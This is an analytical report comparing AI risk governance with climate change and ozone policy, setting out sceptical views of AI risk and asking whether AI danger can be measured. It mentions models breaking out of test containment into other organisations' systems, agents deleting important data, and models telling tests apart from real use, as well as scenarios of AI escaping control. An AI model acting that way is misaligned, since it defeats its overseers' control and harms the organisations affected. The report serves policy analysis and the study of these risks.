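| Scientific consensus | Yes on the fault; partly on how much damage it would do | Yes on most individual flaws; partly on how many attackers will use |

The Y2K repair effort is the only one of the four successes that required a huge number of separate owners of computer systems to act. They did so because an owner who ignored the fault stood to lose the most from it. CFC makers, like AI developers, could expect most of the harm to fall on others, so they had less reason to act without outside pressure.

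## The view that AI will repeat the delay over climate change

Fossil fuels are an extreme case of a product whose harm falls on other people. The person who burns them gets heat, transport or electricity immediately, while the damage spreads across the world and over centuries. Governments have met about climate change almost every year since 1995, and global emissions are much higher now than they were in 1995.

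Pessimists think governments will delay acting on AI as they did on climate change. Businesses are building AI into their ordinary work, as earlier ones did with coal and oil, so restricting it gets harder every year. Whoever develops or uses a stronger model benefits immediately, but much of the risk falls on strangers or comes later. The companies that profit can afford to fight restrictions, and each government fears that if it slows its own developers, a rival will overtake them. The delay could happen even if everyone involved understood the danger and meant no harm, because each could decide that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

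### Nearly forty years of warnings

In 1958 the chemist Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. He found about 315 parts per million, and the level has since risen above 420. Scientists had thirty years of precise data by 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the Earth was warming and highly confident that greenhouse gases were the cause.

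Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that year to assess the science. In the panel's first report, in 1990, its scientists were certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, and they predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade if nothing changed. They were less sure that this warming had begun, because natural variation could still explain the rise in temperature so far. They did not expect to settle the question for at least ten years.

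The first climate treaty, in 1992, contained no binding cuts. In July 1997, five months before negotiators met in Kyoto to agree on some, the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any deal that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries but not developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol still exempted China and India, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

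Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's annual report on the gap between promised and needed emissions cuts. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, so they are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and current pledges to 2.6°C (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026)). UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable.

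### Why agreement and measurement were not enough

By 1995 the IPCC's scientists had concluded that people were having a discernible effect on the climate. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, an academic chapter on both subjects, explains that they still dispute how fast and how far it will change. Emissions kept rising for decades after scientists had agreed on the cause, so consensus wasn't enough to produce action on climate. Action on ozone didn't require complete consensus, since governments limited CFCs in 1987 while scientists were still arguing about what had made the ozone hole.

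Keeling's record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is one of the longest and cleanest in environmental science, and its graph is easy to read. But people can know exactly how fast a danger is growing and still disagree about who should pay to stop it. This should discourage AI researchers who hope that better tests of dangerous capabilities will persuade governments to act.

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay from 2026, a climate campaigner admits that the movement spent years improving its graphs, believing that people who understood the facts would demand action. The campaigner thinks AI safety advocates are making a similar mistake when they lead with bioweapons and rogue systems. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of respondents worried about losing jobs to AI, while 27% worried about misaligned AI, the least common concern. The survey shows which worries are common but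 not which policies people would accept, since someone can worry mainly about work and still support limits on the largest models.

### What did most to cause the delay

Many campaigners blame the fossil fuel industry for the delay, and it did try to cause one. In 1980 a scientist told a task force of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, that warming could have catastrophic effects by the 2060s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this private briefing with what the institute told the public that year. From 1989 the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, argued that the science was unsettled, although its own technical advisers wrote in 1995 that nobody could deny the basic greenhouse effect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and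 Delay Playbook" that industries have used over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate.

Ozone's presence on that list weakens the view that organized doubt was the main cause of the delay over climate change, because DuPont used the same methods and governments limited CFCs anyway. Doubt also explains little of the Senate's 1997 resolution, which was about cost and the exemption for developing countries and did not dispute the science.

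The number of emitters is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit. But millions of computer owners acted on Y2K, because each would have suffered from neglecting it. The G20 countries also produce 76% of emissions, so about twenty governments could have dealt with most of the problem if they had thought it worth the cost.

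Cutting emissions was expensive because almost nothing could replace fossil fuels cheaply, and this probably did the most to delay action. Nuclear power was a partial exception. France got most of its electricity from it by 1990, but reactors were expensive, the Chernobyl accident had frightened the public, and no reactor could run a car. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* estimates that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. Battery packs for electric cars cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and now cost little more than $100.

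The progress made as the prices of substitutes fell supports this explanation. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and the growth of emissions has halved. According to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*, the warming that UNEP expected under current policies was about 1°C lower in 2025 than in 2015. Climate laws and slower growth in heavy industry also helped. But emissions from fossil fuels rose again in 2025, partly because power stations last for decades, and steel, cement and aviation still have no cheap alternative.

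Germany helped bring solar prices down by paying generous subsidies when solar power was still expensive, and Chinese factories then lowered them further by making panels on an enormous scale. Dugoua found a similar pattern with CFCs, as research on substitutes grew rapidly after governments had signed a treaty. Organized campaigns to spread doubt about climate change may have done the most damage by delaying the rules and subsidies that would have made clean energy cheap sooner.

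### Whether AI companies are using the same methods

AI executives have mostly not denied the danger. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that their talk of existential risk is a strategy too, as asking for more research was for tobacco companies. AI companies therefore differ from oil companies more in what they say than in how they lobby. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

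Casper and colleagues are more worried about demands for proof, which nobody can meet for a disaster that has never happened. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, saying that rules must rest on empirical evidence. The same year, seventeen researchers argued that strict AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them had industry ties that their article did not list.

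Some doubt about the risk from AI is sincere, and the comparison with climate change can make it look dishonest. Scientists in 1990 agreed on the physics of greenhouse gases, but AI experts with nothing to gain still disagree about whether loss of control is likely. Casper and colleagues have a good answer to this disagreement. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, which would help governments identify and study risks. A duty to disclose internal research would have been useful in 1980, when the oil industry was hearing privately about catastrophic warming.

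The industry is also spending heavily on elections through super PACs, American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Of the two largest AI networks, Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, opposes state regulation of AI, and Public First supports regulation. Together they spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to a count by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this on one New York primary, which Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety bill, lost.

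The general election went worse for the industry. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million on the midterms, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates. Oil companies have had an easier time because voters dislike paying more for fuel. In 2018, protests forced the French government to abandon a fuel tax rise. Limits on frontier AI would not yet raise most people's bills, which may be why the AI industry's spending has had less effect.

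### What climate policy can offer AI

*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Resources*, compares AI to "climate change on steroids". It borrows an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who thought that even a small chance of catastrophic warming justified strong policies. The same reasoning applies more urgently to AI if the catastrophe could come within years. But the article also warns that good ideas about AI could be ignored, like the federal carbon price that economists have recommended for years and Congress has never adopted.

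Second Thoughts advises patience and recommends building organisations that spend years designing AI policies and getting to know politicians. The Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, drew on the work of similar organisations. The advice is sensible, but the law came more than thirty years after Hansen's testimony, and Congress cut back many of its subsidies in 2025.

Some people who work on climate object that these parallels are interesting but offer few usable steps, and mostly show how poorly governments cooperate. Defenders of the comparison have suggested three steps. Governments could legally bar the release of models with certain measured capabilities. They could penalize countries that leave any agreement. Campaigners could work through groups that already have access to parliaments instead of starting from nothing.

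The second suggestion has the best evidence behind it. Countries outside the ozone treaty faced trade restrictions. The United States, by contrast, could leave the Paris Agreement in January 2026 without any penalty, and UNEP expects its departure and new policies to add to warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. But it is harder to get countries to sign a treaty that penalizes them for leaving. The objectors are therefore partly right, because climate history shows more clearly which agreements fail than how to get a reluctant great power to join a strong one.

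### Where AI differs from climate change

The biggest difference in favour of action is that far fewer actors produce the danger from AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of frontier laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter. AI's dangers may also arrive while today's leaders are still in office, which gives them a more selfish reason to care than politicians had in 1988. It's also easier to stop adding to the danger from AI. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and cutting emissions means rebuilding power stations, factories and transport. A frontier developer can stop a training run in minutes, though nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some developers also acknowledge the risk and have called for pacing, an agreed slowdown, which oil companies never did.

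Other differences make action harder. A country that kept burning coal got cheaper energy, but it didn't expect to dominate the world as a result. Governments and companies do hope for something like that from AI, along with cures for diseases, so they have much more to gain by carrying on while others stop. AI development is also so fast that it leaves little time for diplomacy. Governments took 23 years to get from the first climate treaty to the Paris Agreement, while AI developers release major new models within months of one another. Second Thoughts adds that a safe AI is unlikely ever to beat an unsafe one on price, the way solar power has beaten coal. If that's right, AI may never have the kind of cheaper alternative that finally slowed emissions.

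Late and partial action could also do less good against AI than against climate change. Every tenth of a degree of warming that governments prevent reduces the harm, so even forty years of half-measures have done some good. Second Thoughts argues that most AI risks will also grow gradually, except for the point at which AI could escape human control. *Notes from the other existential risk* is more sceptical that anyone can identify a moment when AI turns dangerous, and warns that people came to treat the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge when it wasn't one. But if there is such a point and nobody knows where it is, a response as slow as the one to climate change could easily come too late.

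Governments have advantages in dealing with AI that they lack with climate change, but these may shrink the longer governments wait. If training gets cheaper, more companies and countries will be able to build dangerous systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power and use it to resist restraint.

### The five conditions in the climate case

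| Condition | 1990 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid signal | Partly: a clear record of carbon dioxide, and one alarming summer | Yes: heatwaves, fires and floods |
| A cheap remedy | Partly: efficiency and nuclear power, with deep cuts very costly | Partly: cheap for electricity and cars, costly for steel, cement and aviation |
| Concentrated producers | No | No: billions of emitters, though the G20 countries produce most emissions |
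| Industry alternatives | No: coal and oil firms had nothing as profitable to sell | Partly: carmakers and power companies can switch, most oil producers can't |
| Scientific consensus | Partly: agreement that warming would come, doubt that it had begun | Yes |

The answers for climate in 1990 are close to those for ozone in 1980, and the signal was stronger for climate. The large difference is in how concentrated the industries were. A few large companies made most CFCs and could also sell the substitutes, whereas clean energy needed new industries to grow in competition with the old ones. The AI industry's concentration is, at least for now, closer to that of CFCs than to that of fossil fuels.

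## The view that AI does not call for this kind of mobilization

Sceptics of AI mobilization would sooner compare AI to electricity or aviation than to CFCs, which governments phased out, or fossil fuels, which climate campaigners want to phase out, because AI is a general technology with many good uses. Electricity and aviation both killed people in their early decades, and became much safer through better engineering and ordinary regulation, without a treaty to hold them back.

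The sceptics disagree about how powerful AI will become. Some think nobody is close to building superintelligence. Others expect AI to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but think people can stay in control of it without emergency measures.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, over decades and under the direction of people and institutions.

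People who hold this view expect AI to spread slowly because a new AI method changes little until companies have built products with it and users have reorganised their work around them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Safety concerns also slow adoption. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but developing them took more than twenty years because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

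Narayanan and Kapoor argue that disaster would take two steps, in which a very capable AI first gains power and then uses it against people. Many safety researchers try to prevent the second step by giving powerful systems the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. A company can give an AI system only the access its job requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and have it shut down automatically when it crosses a set limit. They expect companies to do most of this for commercial reasons, with regulation filling the gaps. They also argue that an AI would have to prove reliable in smaller roles before anyone gave it larger ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly, its owner would never let it run a factory.

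Later measurements support part of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) reported his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. An employer can safely automate work only with the first kind. This gives companies a good reason to keep people in charge, but Narayanan mentions some that rushed to automate and now face problems such as agents deleting important data.

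### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI. They favour resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The model can't distinguish this request from one for marketing, so training it to refuse won't work well. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen their orders, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI.

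The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts that AI is changing the economy slowly, but thinks its risks are abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers. That could justify governments keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They point out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Rivals can match the best models within months, so modest restrictions bring only a short delay. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to decide which models anyone may publish.

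In November, after the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called for a pause in frontier training, the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*.

This argument is strong for misuse, because a criminal needs only a copy of a model or a cheaper imitation. It is weaker for loss of control, where the danger probably comes first from a few developers whose largest data centres are hard to hide. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address comparisons with nuclear testing that are based on what AI could do for a country's armed forces.

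Building resilience on the scale Kapoor and Narayanan propose would still be a mobilization. Schools, hospitals, power companies and small businesses would all have to strengthen their defences, much as computer owners did before 2000. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of this so far, which they blame on slow procedures and too many opportunities to block a decision. They therefore disagree with campaigners partly about which precedent to follow, and would choose something like the Y2K repairs over a test ban. However, AI has no fixed date like the one that made those repairs urgent.

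Some of their proposals would also be dangerous if they are wrong about AI. They want governments to encourage competition, including through models anyone can download, so that no single company or flaw matters too much. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

### The jet-engine comparison

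In June 2026 Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called for an international ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that such a ban would be like banning jet engines in 1920.

LeCun had made a similar comparison in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (TechSpot). He added that turbojets later became "incredibly reliable and safe" and that he expected the same of AI (21st Century Chronicle).

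One of the comparison's two claims is that superintelligence is still too far away for anyone to write sensible rules about it. This claim depends on LeCun's technical views, which many other researchers reject. In April he told an audience at Brown University that large language models seem intelligent only because they handle language well, and that human-like AI needs a new approach (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). If he is wrong, the right date for the comparison may be closer to 1939, when the first jet aircraft flew.

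He also claims that engineers will make the technology safe as they develop it. Engineers did roughly this with jets, but they learned partly from crashes. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the two planes. Manufacturers designed later airliners to avoid the fault.

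People could learn from the Comet crashes because everyone else was still alive and able to ground the other planes. Most AI failures will probably also leave people able to respond. But a superintelligence that escaped human control might prevent people from correcting it or building a safer replacement. LeCun's comparison can't settle whether such a failure is possible, because no jet engine failure could have had that result.

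Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which further observations showed would miss the Earth. But the example doesn't favour waiting. Astronomers issued a warning even though an impact was unlikely. They could also keep observing the asteroid without making it more dangerous, whereas AI researchers may have to build more capable systems to find out whether those systems are safe.

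### False alarms and the cost of nuclear caution

Sceptics also point to how often people have panicked about technology. According to Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), safety fears have taken over public debate about once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Some specific predictions have failed. Geoffrey Hinton, who later warned about the dangers of AI, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would almost disappear within five years, but their numbers have grown. The election manipulation that many people expected from AI had not happened by 2025 either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

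Governments have sometimes acted on such fears and later reversed themselves. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

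Nuclear power is the example in which caution did the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the backlash that limited its use, mainly to show that countries don't race to deploy a technology whose accidents happen at home. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany, which shut down about half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The economists estimate that the shutdown cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

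Fear was only one of nuclear power's problems. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The harm from restricting AI would also differ from the harm in Germany, where coal replaced nuclear reactors and made people ill. If governments delayed the next generation of AI, people would keep using the present one. They would mainly lose the new generation's benefits during the delay, which could still include lives saved by new medicines.

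Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that the current alarm about AI is false. In 1983 the warning about CFCs also looked like a false alarm, and two years later scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

### How the sceptics have responded to 2026

The original case for AI as a normal technology relied on the idea that risks come far more from deploying AI than from developing it. The incidents of summer 2026 count against that idea, because the models got into other organisations' systems while developers were still testing them. Nobody had adopted the models yet, so slow adoption offered no protection. A sceptic can fairly reply that isolating a test properly is ordinary engineering, but the developers who knew these models best had failed to do it.

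The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks sceptics have run out of excuses. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even cautious colleagues agreed it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and he objects to people who respond by naming some further feat that would worry them. The mathematical results are also a problem for Narayanan, who said in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He can reply that proofs are easy to check and that he expected AI to do best at such tasks.

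Other sceptics have changed their views little. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport answered Anthropic employees who had warned that AI could kill billions of people. He says nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and dismisses the idea of AI improving itself as something futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

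That idea, known as recursive self-improvement, now has more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration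 compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In his most recent statement, a short post from September that predates METR's assessment, Narayanan responded to a chart of how much of its work Anthropic had automated. He argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't guarantee faster progress, that faster progress doesn't guarantee self-improvement, and that self-improvement doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, he says, yet they release products only moderately faster. METR's finding weakens the first part of this argument, at least for Anthropic, but does not settle the rest.

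He also thinks the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. However clever an AI becomes, a new cancer drug may still need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years. This is a convincing reason to expect the benefits of AI to arrive slowly, but it is less reassuring about the dangers, because some harmful actions, such as breaking into a computer network, don't require long trials.

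In the same post, Narayanan concedes that people could lose control if AI research became a closed loop without them, and he writes that such a loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a developer uses. A rule against closed loops would restrict developers before any disaster had happened, so on this point he is closer to the people who want limits than his earlier essays suggest. The two sides could plausibly agree on such a rule while disagreeing about whether superintelligence is near.

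### Which observations would count for each side

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because the view is about what happens afterward. This makes the view hard to refute by pointing to capability alone, but they have also made some predictions that could fail. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A large and lasting lead for AI would contradict that prediction.

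| What to watch | Would support the sceptics | Would support people who want limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The speed-up levels off because experiments, chips or human judgment hold it back | Each model speeds up work on the next, and people do less and less of it |
| Use in high-stakes work | Companies keep people in charge until reliability catches up | Companies hand over the work while agents still fail unpredictably |
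| Forecasting and persuasion | AI does about as well as trained teams | AI wins clearly and consistently |
| Rogue or misused agents | Ordinary security measures contain them | An agent gets past several independent defences, or resists being shut down outside a test |

Evidence on the first three could build up over months or years, leaving governments some time to respond. A failure of the last kind might be the first clear sign that the sceptics were wrong, and it could also cause the damage that limits were meant to prevent.

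## Whether AI danger can be measured as ozone and fallout were

Governments could act before such a failure if somebody could measure the danger as it grew. Earlier generations could track ozone thickness over Antarctica and strontium-90 in children's teeth. AI researchers publish many numbers, some of which are changing very fast, but people disagree about what they mean for safety.

Four features made the ozone and strontium readings persuasive. They measured a physical quantity, so they could be compared across years and laboratories. The people who took them did not work for the CFC makers or the weapons programmes. Scientists could explain how thinner ozone or more strontium would harm people. And anyone could tell whether a change in the readings was good or bad. The weakest of the four was strontium's link to harm, because experts disputed how dangerous such small doses were, but hardly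 anyone thought more strontium would benefit children.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, the organisation that assessed Anthropic's progress, is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, whatever time the AI needs. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and for most tasks it averages their successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

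P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half. If b were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes and that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warn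 that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Ozone measurement did not have this problem, since changes in the ozone layer never forced scientists to replace the Dobson unit.

METR's time horizons are given in hours, but they depend on which people METR times and which tasks it picks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours,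 although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

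An outside organisation measures how long a task AI agents can complete unaided, and the upward trend is easy to understand. But the link between this measure and harm is weak, because an agent that can complete a day-long task could repair a hospital's software or break into it. The ability to complete longer tasks is also what customers are paying for.

### How well a model predicts text

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This stage is called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms, and reverse the sign. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.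 OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

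Loss is the closest thing AI has to a Dobson unit. It can be measured without grading answers, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But average loss per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.77 and 0.59. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this is easy, and dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would largely correct the difference.

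A harder problem is that loss doesn't reflect what developers do to a model after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

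The sevenfold change has rival explanations too. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up and may soon flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. METR's own capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, show no matching change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use extra output. An earlier acceleration, when reasoning models arrived, was just as uneven, and the research group Epoch AI found no sign of it on one of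 its four measures.

Nobody can tell from a model's loss how dangerous it will be, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned to stop the development of superintelligence, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

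### Tests for dangerous abilities and counts of incidents

Dangerous-capability tests come closer to measuring harm. An evaluator gives a model part of a harmful project, such as finding a way into a network, and records how often it succeeds. Other tests compare people who have AI help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about their successors, a common problem when new models come out before a trial ends.

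Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR researchers studied 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap (METR's *Notes*). Good behaviour in an obvious test of honesty therefore reveals little about how a model will behave in actual use. Bad behaviour is still informative, so these tests are better for detecting problems than for ruling them out. Benchmarks can also overstate ability. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a popular programming test.

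Incident counts require no access to AI companies and record harm that has already happened. The news-based tally cited by the World Internet Conference rose by about 70% from 2024 to 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, though, incidents per use fell by about 15%. Such a tally is also a poor measure of the risk of rare catastrophes. It could double because of fake videos while the risk of losing control of AI stayed the same, or stay flat while that risk grew.

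| Indicator | Physical quantity | Independent instrument | Known link to harm | Readable direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone thickness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strontium-90 in teeth | Yes | Yes | Partly: the size of the harm was in dispute | Yes |
| Time horizon | No: depends on the tasks and people chosen | Yes, for public models | No | Yes, for capability |
| Pretraining loss | Partly: exact, but depends on the text and tokens | No: developers measure it | No | Yes, for capability |
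| Dangerous-capability tests | No | Partly: developers run many of them | Partly | Partly: a good result may mislead |
| Incident counts | No | Yes | Yes for everyday harm, no for catastrophe | Partly: use and news coverage also grow |

### Why no reading gives a probability of catastrophe

Astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid impact because they know the laws of gravity and the size of their measurement errors. Estimating the risk of a catastrophic attack with AI requires multiplying at least three probabilities: that a model can do the damage, that somebody tries to use it that way, and that the defences fail. A capability test helps estimate only the first. Suppose a test shows that a model certainly can do the damage. If there is a 1% chance that somebody tries this year and a 10% chance that the defences fail, the risk is 0.1%. With the same test result, the risk is 25%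 if both chances are 50%.

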